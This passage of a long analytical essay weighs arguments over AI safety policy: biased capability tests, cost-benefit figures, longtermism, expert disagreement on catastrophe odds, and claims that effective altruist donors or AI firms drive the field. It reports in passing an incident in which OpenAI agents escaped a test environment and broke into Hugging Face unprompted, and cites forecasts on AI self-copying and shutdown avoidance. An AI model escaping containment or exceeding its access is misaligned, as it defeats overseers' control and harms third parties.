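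Douglas's point applies to the count itself. Suppose three more of the volunteers with the model nearly finished the task but each made one easily fixed mistake, and nobody in the other group came as close. Counting those three as successes makes the score 12 to 5, a gap that luck would produce less than 3% of the time, so the model now fails even the 5% standard. The company's staff also decided how long the volunteers had, whether to recruit biology graduates or schoolteachers, and how hard to work at getting past the model's refusals. An outsider who sees only the final percentage cannot correct for any of those decisions.

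A false alarm harms the company, while a missed danger would mostly harm people outside it. So even honest employees may decide doubtful cases in their employer's favor. A safety campaigner running the same test would be tempted the other way. Either could reduce the problem by writing down the standard before the test and publishing the doubtful cases afterward.

### The parts of a policy argument

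A legislator who accepts that a model is dangerous still has to decide what to do about it. The case for any particular rule has five parts, and most of them mix facts with values.

| Part of the case | What evidence bears on | What remains a value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the catastrophe is | How much evidence to demand before acting |
| Severity | How many people would die | How much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors |
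| Whose lives count | How many people, living and future, the harm would reach | Whether foreigners and the unborn count as much as living citizens |
| Acceptable cost | What the rule would cost in money and lost benefits | How much to give up for a given cut in risk |
| The policy's effect | How far the rule would reduce the risk | Only how much proof to require |

The policy's effect is the most purely empirical of these, and advocates cannot make up for a weakness there by appealing to the stakes.

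Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Economists estimate it from how much extra pay people want for dangerous jobs, or what they spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,300 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, a sum economists call the value of a statistical life.

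Suppose an AI safety policy would cost $50 billion. If each life is valued at $13 million, the lives of 340 million Americans total $4.42 quadrillion. The policy breaks even if it reduces the chance of everyone's death by about 1 in 88,000 ($50 billion divided by $4.42 quadrillion). Each American would pay $147 for that reduction in their risk of dying, the same rate as in the $1,300 example.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with updated values, now gives a slightly higher figure of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, the policy needs to cut the risk by only about 1 in 97,000.

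Even the official figures depend on disputed value judgments. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value children's lives at twice the adult figure. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi's objection that the approach had no sound rationale, and PolicyRisk reports that the commission went back to a single value for all ages in February 2026. Doubling the value placed on the lives of the roughly 73 million Americans under 18 would move the break-even point from 1 in 88,000 to about 1 in 107,000.

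Timing has a larger effect. Government economists discount future benefits, partly because money spent now could earn a return elsewhere and partly because people prefer benefits sooner. If the deaths would come in ten years, a 7% annual discount roughly halves the value of preventing them, and the policy has to cut the risk by 1 in 45,000. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that extinction risk itself makes people more impatient, since a society that may not survive has less reason to invest in its future. A higher risk would then weaken the incentive to reduce it.

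The next table changes whose lives count and adds the possibility that the policy itself causes deaths. The assumption is that slowing AI by a year would delay medical advances that could have prevented one death in ten that year. About 3 million Americans and 60 million people worldwide die annually, so the delay would result in 300,000 American deaths, or 6 million worldwide. The one-in-ten rate and the figure of a trillion future people are both guesses for illustration.

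| Whose lives count | The policy costs only $50 billion | It also delays medicine by a year |
|---|---|---|
| Living Americans | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Everyone alive, equally | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 1,400 |
| Everyone alive and a trillion future people | 1 in 260 million | 1 in 170,000 |

Counting foreigners' lives makes a policy much easier to justify if it costs only money, but makes almost no difference if it delays medicine, because foreigners would die from the delay as well as from the catastrophe. The monetary value placed on a life also hardly matters when the policy delays medicine, because the comparison is mostly between one set of deaths and another. Counting future people makes the delay worthwhile, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, whereas a year's delay in curing cancer would do them little harm.

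*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers the complaint that arguments about catastrophe are too cautious because they count an activity's dangers and forget its benefits, and calls it partially fair. The complaint is a fair criticism of advocates who leave out the benefits of AI, but how much medical progress would be lost by slowing AI is a factual question on which accelerationists also need evidence.

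### The role of longtermism

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set out to show that the case for AI safety does not depend on longtermism, although critics often treat longtermism as its essential premise. They use only ordinary cost-benefit analysis to ask whether the US government should spend up to $400 billion over a decade on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

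Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in one. They suppose that the whole programme would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the Transportation Department's range for 2021, gives $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the value to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

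About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. That share is worth $517 billion, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even without counting foreigners or future generations.

The argument's weak point is its estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like this one, and say it seems plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They acknowledge that they don't have room to defend this fully. On their cautious assumptions, the programme fails the cost-benefit test if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but that is also a judgement.

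Most of the money would go to biosecurity. AI safety research and governance work make up at most $10 billion, which would break even by the same method if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000. It would fund research and institutions without delaying anyone's medicine. The calculation supports funding AI safety much more clearly than it supports a pause in AI development.

Neither Shulman nor Thornley is disinterested. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and Thornley was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre of longtermist research. But they show their calculations, so a reader who distrusts them can put in different numbers. They also make an argument that is unwelcome to longtermists, which is that a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations would impose extreme costs on living people for tiny reductions in risk,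 and voters would reject it. If the calculation included a trillion future people, for example, cutting the risk by one in a million would be worth $13 trillion. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus whatever citizens will voluntarily pay for the sake of the future. If Americans paid $5 a year each, they would provide $1.65 billion annually, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough for extensive refuges where survivors could start again.

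The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk was justified in most of the scenarios he modelled, without placing any value on future generations. Jones compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. As in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the answer depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

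Counting only people alive today can also lead to the opposite policy. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine, and a superintelligent system might provide it. Bostrom concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, launching the system can raise average life expectancy even when the chance of catastrophe is 97%. If 3 people in 100 survived and lived another 1,400 years each, they would live 4,200 more years in total, compared with 4,000 for 100 people with 40 years left each.

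An average like that can hide 97 deaths. Bostrom adds more complicated models that allow for diminishing value in very long lives. The online version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also warns that it leaves out other important considerations, including how the timing looks to someone whose main aim is to minimise extinction risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticises the exercise in *Full speed ahead*, calling it "abhorrent" to argue for acceleration in present circumstances.

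In these calculations, Bostrom leaves out future generations, as do Shulman and Thornley, so longtermism cannot explain why their recommendations differ so much. Bostrom assumes that AI could extend lives enormously and asks when to launch it, while Shulman and Thornley ask whether to pay for precautions. Someone could consistently support both the precautions and an early launch. A pause of many years is harder to defend, because its advocates must show that AI is very dangerous, that its medical benefits are small or distant, or that people who do not yet exist count for a great deal.

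Ordinary people's views on extinction depend on what they are asked to consider. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they told respondents to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

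### Very small probabilities

Highway engineers can count the deaths on a road before and after they put up a barrier, but no similar comparison can show whether an AI law prevented extinction. If an advocate estimates that a $50 billion law would cut the risk by 1 in 50,000, and a critic estimates 1 in 500,000, the law passes a cost-benefit test on the first figure and fails on the second. The available evidence isn't precise enough to show which estimate is closer, though evidence about whether auditors find dangerous flaws, and whether developers fix them, would still help.

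A small chance of doing harm counts as much as a small chance of doing good. A badly designed law might move AI development to a country with no safety rules and raise the risk by 1 in 50,000. Advocates who count tiny benefits therefore have to look for tiny harms too, and it may then be unclear which are larger.

Very large stakes can also make almost any probability seem high enough to justify acting. Jeffrey described this pattern in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to act as if God exists. In his more modest example, knowledge is worth about a thousand times the effort of looking for it, so inquiry is reasonable even if the chance of success is only 1 in 1,000. If the prize is a trillion future lives, a campaigner can use the same reasoning to justify nearly anything.

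*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats the destruction of humanity as an infinite harm, which outweighs any finite benefit even if it is very improbable, and concludes that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not apply. This reflects the idea that extinction differs from other losses because nobody recovers from it. But a legislator can't use this approach to choose between two precautions, since both have infinite value. If a safety law has any chance of backfiring and causing extinction, its expected harm is also infinite.

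Counting only living people avoids the worst of this. At $13 million a life, removing a one-in-a-million chance that every American dies is worth at most $4.4 billion. Someone who believes the danger is that small should reject the $50 billion policy even if it would work perfectly.

The price put on a life is still open to doubt. Economists infer it from the extra pay people accept for slightly more dangerous jobs, and those people know that if they die, their children and their country will go on. They may think the death of everyone at once is far worse than the same number of separate deaths, and economists cannot tell from wage data how much worse. Anyone who multiplies the price by 340 million is assuming that it is no worse.

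### Why experts disagree about the odds

Expert estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%, and calls the estimates guesses. Shulman and Thornley note that machine-learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed slightly. The chance of catastrophe is a factual question, so differences in values should not directly produce different estimates, though values might affect them indirectly if people believe what suits them.

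In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave much higher odds of an AI catastrophe than superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. To test whether discussion narrows the gap, the institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly and asked them to find out why (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 2024). The median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group, who were all specialists, and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters.

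According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the exercise took place in April and May 2023. Participants read each other's best arguments, talked at length and looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much, and the researchers expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Hugging Face incident bears on that question because the agents got out of their test environment. However, the break-in was over before OpenAI's own alert, so it did not show whether the agents could resist an attempt to stop them.

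The groups were closer about the distant future. For the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics estimated a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. The sceptics therefore did see danger in AI, but they expected change to come more slowly and people to have more time to adapt.

The researchers traced most of the dispute to these long-range expectations and to differences in worldview. Both groups wanted extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that a species which had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would soon die out, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would stay in charge of machines cleverer than themselves. A few years of new evidence may not shift such background assumptions about how the world works. But the institute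 chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, so they are not a fair sample of experts. It has since set up a standing panel that makes repeated forecasts about AI, so researchers can score the near-term ones.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers a different explanation. Field surveyed 111 AI experts about safety arguments and basic safety concepts. Their views fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they might be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek things like resources and survival. The experts who knew least about such concepts were also the least worried. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

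Ignorance may explain some of the lack of concern, but the survey cannot show whether the ignorance came first. People who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it, and most of what they would read comes from people who are already worried. The 2023 exercise also counts against a simple version of Field's explanation, because the sceptics who took part studied the arguments closely and remained sceptical. Neither study traces the disagreement mainly to moral values, but neither was designed to measure how much values contribute to it.

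The disagreement matters much more for some policies than for others. If an existential catastrophe means the death of everyone, the $50 billion policy has to remove about 1% of the risk to break even for the sceptics, who put that risk at 0.12%, but only about one part in 18,000 for the concerned group. Both groups could support it if they thought it would work. If the policy also delays medicine by a year, it has to remove about three quarters of the risk to break even for the sceptics, but less than half of 1% for the concerned group.

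## Is AI safety a project of effective altruists and Democrats?

Legislators usually rely on advisers, and critics of AI safety say that too many of those advisers owe their jobs to the same few donors. The strongest version of the accusation that the facts allow is that a handful of rich effective altruists have paid for every stage of the argument: the researchers who study catastrophic risk, the think tanks that testify about it, the congressional staff who help write the bills and the campaigners who demand them. If so, the apparent consensus is one group's opinion, repeated by people who depend on its grants. Critics add that the group is overwhelmingly left-wing and that its rules would put Democrats and their allies in charge of AI.

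### How the accusation developed

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was placing AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded the salaries of more than a dozen fellows. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the grant-maker's funds. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic leader, relied on three colleagues for AI legislation, two of them Republicans, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

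Federal law lets nonprofits pay for such fellows, as the American Association for the Advancement of Science does. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight still saw a conflict of interest, because fellows could help write laws on subjects where their funder wanted particular policies. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. However, an Open Philanthropy document from 2022 had said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

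Most of the critics in that article were not conservatives. One was Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He and Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would help OpenAI and Anthropic by steering Congress towards rules that only large companies could meet. Two years later the accusation came from the right, which saw the AI industry as the victim. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against the technology.

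*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a few effective altruist donors. She estimated that those donors had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work and thinks technology has greatly improved human life.

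Sacks cited polling as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which includes the same two figures, puts Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%. Americans' doubts can therefore be explained without anything specific to the United States. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the donors talk about.

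By the summer of 2026, critics were also attacking the movement's values. *Misanthropic Altruism* (Pirate Wires, 2026), an essay first published in Compact, complained that effective altruists regard a parent's special love for a daughter as an evolutionary defect. In September, after Coxon had resigned and Amodei had called for a slower pace, the administration joined in. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

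*The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Trump posted that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about climate change. He predicted that they would turn out to be working for others who did not have America's interests at heart. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

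Curi and Caputo report that a Trump political adviser who does not work in the White House wrote the memo that circulated there that month, although it is often called a White House memo. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser named Amodei as one of the movement's builders and also brought up abortion and veganism, without connecting Amodei to either. In his newspaper column *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* (2026), the philosopher Peter Singer says the memo's title describes it as opposition research. He complains that it digs up his most controversial opinions without showing that they influenced the movement.

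The accusers have interests too. Sacks is a technology investor, and Palantir sells AI software to the military. The Defense Department was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused in February to lift its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human intervention. During the dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said people were using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The dispute explains why he raised the subject, but it doesn't settle whether the funding network exists.

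### Known ties and suspected plans

The Stanford Review gives the most detailed account of AI safety as a project of effective altruists. It argues that they planned the campaign that followed the Hugging Face incident and called for a slowdown. Much of the article consists of facts that anyone can check, but its main conclusion goes well beyond them.

| Event | Ties and actions on record | What the Review infers |
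|---|---|---|
| Bills in Congress | Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced bills two days after OpenAI's announcement. Both have received donations from Anthropic. | The bills were part of the campaign. |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, openly helped organise the letter. Their leaders or funders have EA ties. | The movement used the employees who signed. |
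| The METR and Redwood report | The investigators had worked for EA groups, and EA donors fund Redwood. | The report prepared the ground for what came next. |
| Coxon's resignation | The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before his post. Encode's general counsel was among the first to share it. | The network planned a media run. |

The evidence of planning is strongest for Coxon. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, so the people who shared his post within 15 minutes probably learned of it some other way. The interview shows that he had spoken to at least one newspaper in advance. People who resign in protest often do that, and it is little evidence of a plan covering the whole summer.

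The Review bases its case for the larger plan on the order of events and on who knew whom. But the sequence began when OpenAI's agents broke into another company without anyone telling them to, and people who already feared such a thing would have reacted quickly with or without a plan. The personal ties are also weak evidence. In a field this small, researchers with the same worry tend to end up with the same employers and funders, so an investigator would find about as many connections among people who had planned nothing, and the likelihood ratio, as described earlier, is close to 1.

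Some of the ties are weaker than they sound. The Review treats an account on the EA Forum, a public website, as a sign of belonging to the network. It lists one held by the Forecasting Research Institute, which has published the sceptics' low estimates of AI risk alongside the specialists' high ones. It also calls Jason Crawford, a former employer of one of the letter's organisers, an effective altruist, though he is best known for promoting faster technological progress. It says that the investor Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, but he was one of several founders. The article ends by raising the question of the network's "ultimate motives", without saying what they might be, and acknowledges that the network's proposals could reduce existential risk.

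The ties between EA and Anthropic are much closer. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021, and in 2023 an Open Philanthropy official held one of the four seats on its board. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* says that Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor until his conviction for fraud, was also an early investor. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, once shared a home with Dario Amodei and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. She told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", and her brother also denies being a member. Their denials may be sincere, but they matter less than the investments and the board seat, which are ties to the movement however the Amodeis describe themselves.

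### How effective altruists and rationalists lean

The best evidence on effective altruists' politics is Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024*, which about 1,850 people answered. Of these, 70% placed themselves on the left and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% chose libertarian.

EA has no membership list, so the survey could not use a random sample. People chose whether to answer, and committed members were probably more likely to see and finish it. Conservatives might also have felt less welcome and not responded. But even if right-leaning members were five times less likely to respond than left-leaning ones, the left would still outnumber the right by about 3 to 1. A harder problem is that the survey can't show how many respondents are Democrats, because many live outside the United States and it didn't ask Americans how they vote.

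The survey also covered people who give to malaria charities or campaign against factory farms. Singer cites its finding that 61% would direct the movement's resources to relieving the present suffering of people and animals, while 35% preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* notes that global health and poverty dominated the early surveys. The 70% figure describes effective altruists generally, and the minority who work on AI may have different political leanings.

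Rationalists look less like Democrats. In *2022 Survey Results*, from the rationalist website LessWrong, 165 people described their politics. Libertarians were the largest group, at 34%, followed by liberals at 27% and social democrats at 16%. Liberals, social democrats and socialists together made up about half. Only three respondents called themselves conservative. The sample is small, the figures are four years old, and the organiser admitted a mistake in how the question handled "other" answers. Volunteer surveys remain the main source on the group, and the organiser of the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* called its demographic data the best view of who uses the site. Still, the large share of libertarians makes a plot to expand the government seem unlikely.

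Dislike of Trump is easy to find in the movement. On the EA Forum, *The comprehensive case against Trump* argues that his cuts to foreign aid will kill millions of people, and *Are US EAs prepared for democratic backsliding* says the Republican Party is no longer substantially committed to democracy. These are individual opinions, though many of the 70% probably share them. The first post's complaints concern aid and vaccines, so AI isn't needed to explain that hostility. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* blames the movement's Democratic voting on Singer's views about the moral status of newborn babies. A simpler explanation is that young graduates in large cities mostly lean left.

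Federal records of individual donations list a donor's employer and occupation but not their philosophy, so nobody can calculate from them alone how effective altruists as a group divide their money. Moskovitz is a Democratic donor who announced $20 million in gifts in 2016 to help defeat Trump. Bankman-Fried was one of the Democrats' largest donors in the 2022 midterms, but his colleague Ryan Salame gave more than $20 million to Republicans in the same period and later pleaded guilty to making illegal contributions. Tallinn is Estonian, and American law bars foreign nationals from giving to candidates.

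A Republican who suspects that most American effective altruists vote against his party is very likely right. That gives him a reason to ask whether a proposed rule would treat his party fairly. But a left-leaning engineer can still design a sound test for dangerous models.

### What the donors paid for

The grants that Politico reported in 2023 give some idea of the scale.

| Recipient | Amount from Open Philanthropy | Date |
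|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $97 million | About 2019 and 2021 |
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 |
| RAND, a large think tank | $15.5 million | 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | 2022 |
| The first Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |

These grants total about $151 million. They are only some of Open Philanthropy's grants, and part of the money went to biosecurity research. Georgetown's center depended on Open Philanthropy for almost all its funding.

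Much larger totals include more than spending on the AI debate. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) cites an estimate by the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, of $5.9 billion over six years. The newspaper presents this as evidence of spending on the debate, but the estimate combines left-of-centre political causes, nonprofit grants, lobbying and other spending. Effective altruist donors give a great deal to causes unrelated to AI. According to Singer, GiveWell alone has directed more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, mostly for health in poor countries. Weiss-Blatt's figure of more than $1 billion is more relevant, although it includes technical research as well as campaigning.

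The other two big funders are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Tallinn and other donors, and the Future of Life Institute. The Stanford Review lists both as backers of Encode AI and Redwood Research. Weiss-Blatt traces much of the field's money to four men: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. That is very few people for a field that advises governments, and Bankman-Fried's bankruptcy showed how suddenly the field can lose one of its funders. Technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to two super PACs in August 2025, more than all the grants in the table combined.

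Funding has helped AI safety advocates gain access to policymakers in Washington. In April 2023, the month RAND received $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI, its researcher Jeff Alstott emailed around a proposal to require licences for advanced systems. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked recipients to keep it off the internet. RAND said that the document was not final and that the grants had no influence on its recommendations. Outsiders can't verify that the grants had no influence, and circulating the proposal privately was a poor way to earn trust.

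But the recipients did not all want the same policies. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing to Congress and joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Yet Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI took $30 million, and its president later co-founded Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes regulation. Three years after Alstott's email, Congress had not passed a licensing law.

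### Humans First and Irreplaceable

Critics also accuse the network of astroturfing, which means paying for a campaign and passing it off as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. They can cite two campaigns, both of which began at the Center for AI Safety.

In March 2026 a few dozen people met in a New York church hall under the name Humans First. The Washington Examiner reports that Joe Allen, a colleague of Steve Bannon, represented the MAGA right. Jeremy Ornstein, who had made his name in the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group, helped organise the meeting. A month later Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". Its new leader was Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise Trump's rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking Trump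 to examine and approve the most powerful models before release.

Humans First grew out of a Center for AI Safety project, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the early work. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, called the new conservative identity a change of "wrapper". Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years, that Humans First had separated from it before she arrived, and that she had taken none of his money. She said the group changed direction because left and right campaign too differently to work in one group. She was raising money at the time, and the Examiner's article names no donors who had replaced Moskovitz.

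Irreplaceable, a campaign aimed at students, began at the end of August 2026. Protos, a website that mostly covers cryptocurrency, reports in *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* that Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week to help arrange October walkouts at more than 100 colleges. The campaign wants governments to pause AI and put it under public control. Its staff include veterans of the climate movement, among them Ornstein, who was its strategist while also working for the Center for AI Safety. The founder of an AI safety fellowship told other effective altruists that the campaign came from the Center for AI Safety. Irreplaceable mentions an education fund and an action fund on its privacy page but names no donors on its public pages. Protos is hostile to the campaign and published no reply from it.

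The same nonprofit therefore helped start one campaign for Trump's supporters and another for left-wing students, and the same organiser worked on both. Companies that lobby both parties also choose a different messenger for each, and unions and political parties pay organisers too. Kremer was a well-known conservative activist long before she took up AI. The real fault is the missing information about donors. Students asked to walk out of class should be able to find out who is paying the person asking them, and voters who see advertisements against regulation should be able to find out who is paying for them.

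Humans First is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI safety is a Democratic project. The Bull Moose Project says that the network hires a few Republicans as cover while its staff, donors and aims stay Democratic. But the letter asked Donald Trump's government to decide which models companies may release, and Democrats who wanted to control AI would be unlikely to start by giving him that power.

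### People outside the network

Concern about machines escaping control is much older than effective altruism. Singer points out that Alan Turing raised it in the 1950s, half a century before Oxford students started the movement. Geoffrey Hinton does not owe his reputation to any donor to AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, is a less clear example. He began warning the public in 2023, and in 2025 he founded a safety nonprofit, LawZero, with money from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and others. The funding cannot have caused his opinion, because he had already stated it publicly, but it may now make the opinion harder for him to give up.

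In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, Bannon, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Bannon was therefore fighting the AI companies months before Humans First met in the church hall, so that campaign cannot be the source of his views.

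Most of these Republicans did not base their arguments on the risk of human extinction. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator and former school counsellor, wanted to save her state's protections for children and otherwise favoured light regulation. Greene objected that the ban violated states' rights. Their objections show that conservatives will support limits on AI companies for conservative reasons, but are much weaker evidence of how many conservatives fear losing control of an AI system.

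Religious critics vary in the same way. A group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate, though responsibly. Jeff Grenell, a pastor who signed, worries that AI will do people's thinking for them. Allen calls trying to create something greater than the human mind one of the "most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for caution, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave humans a special place that nothing should take over. Most effective altruists would reject that belief, but it leads to the same fear of superhuman machines as longtermism does.

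Even Trump's White House accepted part of the case for AI safety for a time. The Week's *AI*, a review of press commentary from May 2026, describes a plan for a working group that would consider formal government checks on new models before release. One commentator attributed the change partly to the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had alarmed national security officials, and partly to Sacks's departure from his post in March. In the same month Dean Ball, who had advised Trump's White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden's, jointly called for independent audits of developers' safety claims. By September Trump was calling the danger a hoax, so party loyalty and EA membership are both poor guides to who will take it seriously at a given time.

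### What shared funding can explain

The movement's defenders mostly answer a different accusation, that effective altruism is all about slowing down AI. Singer called this "a complete mischaracterization" in an Associated Press interview that La Nación carried as *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*. He has often complained that some members pay too much attention to extinction, and he has never considered himself an AI doomer. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, made a similar point in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He said that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but global health has received much more money for years.

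Both could be right, and AI safety could still depend on effective altruists, because a rich movement might spend a small part of its money on AI and still be the main supporter of a small field. Robinson has been close to the field himself, as one of the first five members of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. He added that his organisation supports the movement without directing it. Sjir Hoeijmakers of the charity platform Giving What We Can said that EA has no leader or spokesperson, which makes central direction less likely. The donors are still just as important, because they can decide what to fund without giving anyone orders.

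Donors' choice of whom to fund affects which questions researchers study, since a scholar who thinks the fear of extinction is silly will have to find money elsewhere. Matching warnings from a Horizon fellow, a Georgetown researcher and a nonprofit campaigner are therefore weaker evidence than matching warnings from three people with no common funder. They are still some evidence, because donors also look for people who already know the subject, and some grantees publicly disagree with each other.

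Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who once found effective altruists' interest in AI off-putting, attended their New York conference in October 2026. He said that without the movement's pioneers, nobody would take AI safety very seriously even now. If he is right, the donors' money explains much of why the field had researchers, think tanks and trained congressional staff ready when the public became interested. It does not explain why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or why a new model's hacking skills frightened officials who worked for Trump.

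## Is AI safety a way for AI companies to hold back rivals?

Anthropic has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for stricter rules on AI companies, including Anthropic. One explanation is that its leaders believe their own warnings of catastrophe. Another is regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulation meant to restrain them to their own advantage. On this view, Anthropic wants rules it can afford to follow and its competitors can't, and the warnings help it get them.

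### Bootleggers and Baptists

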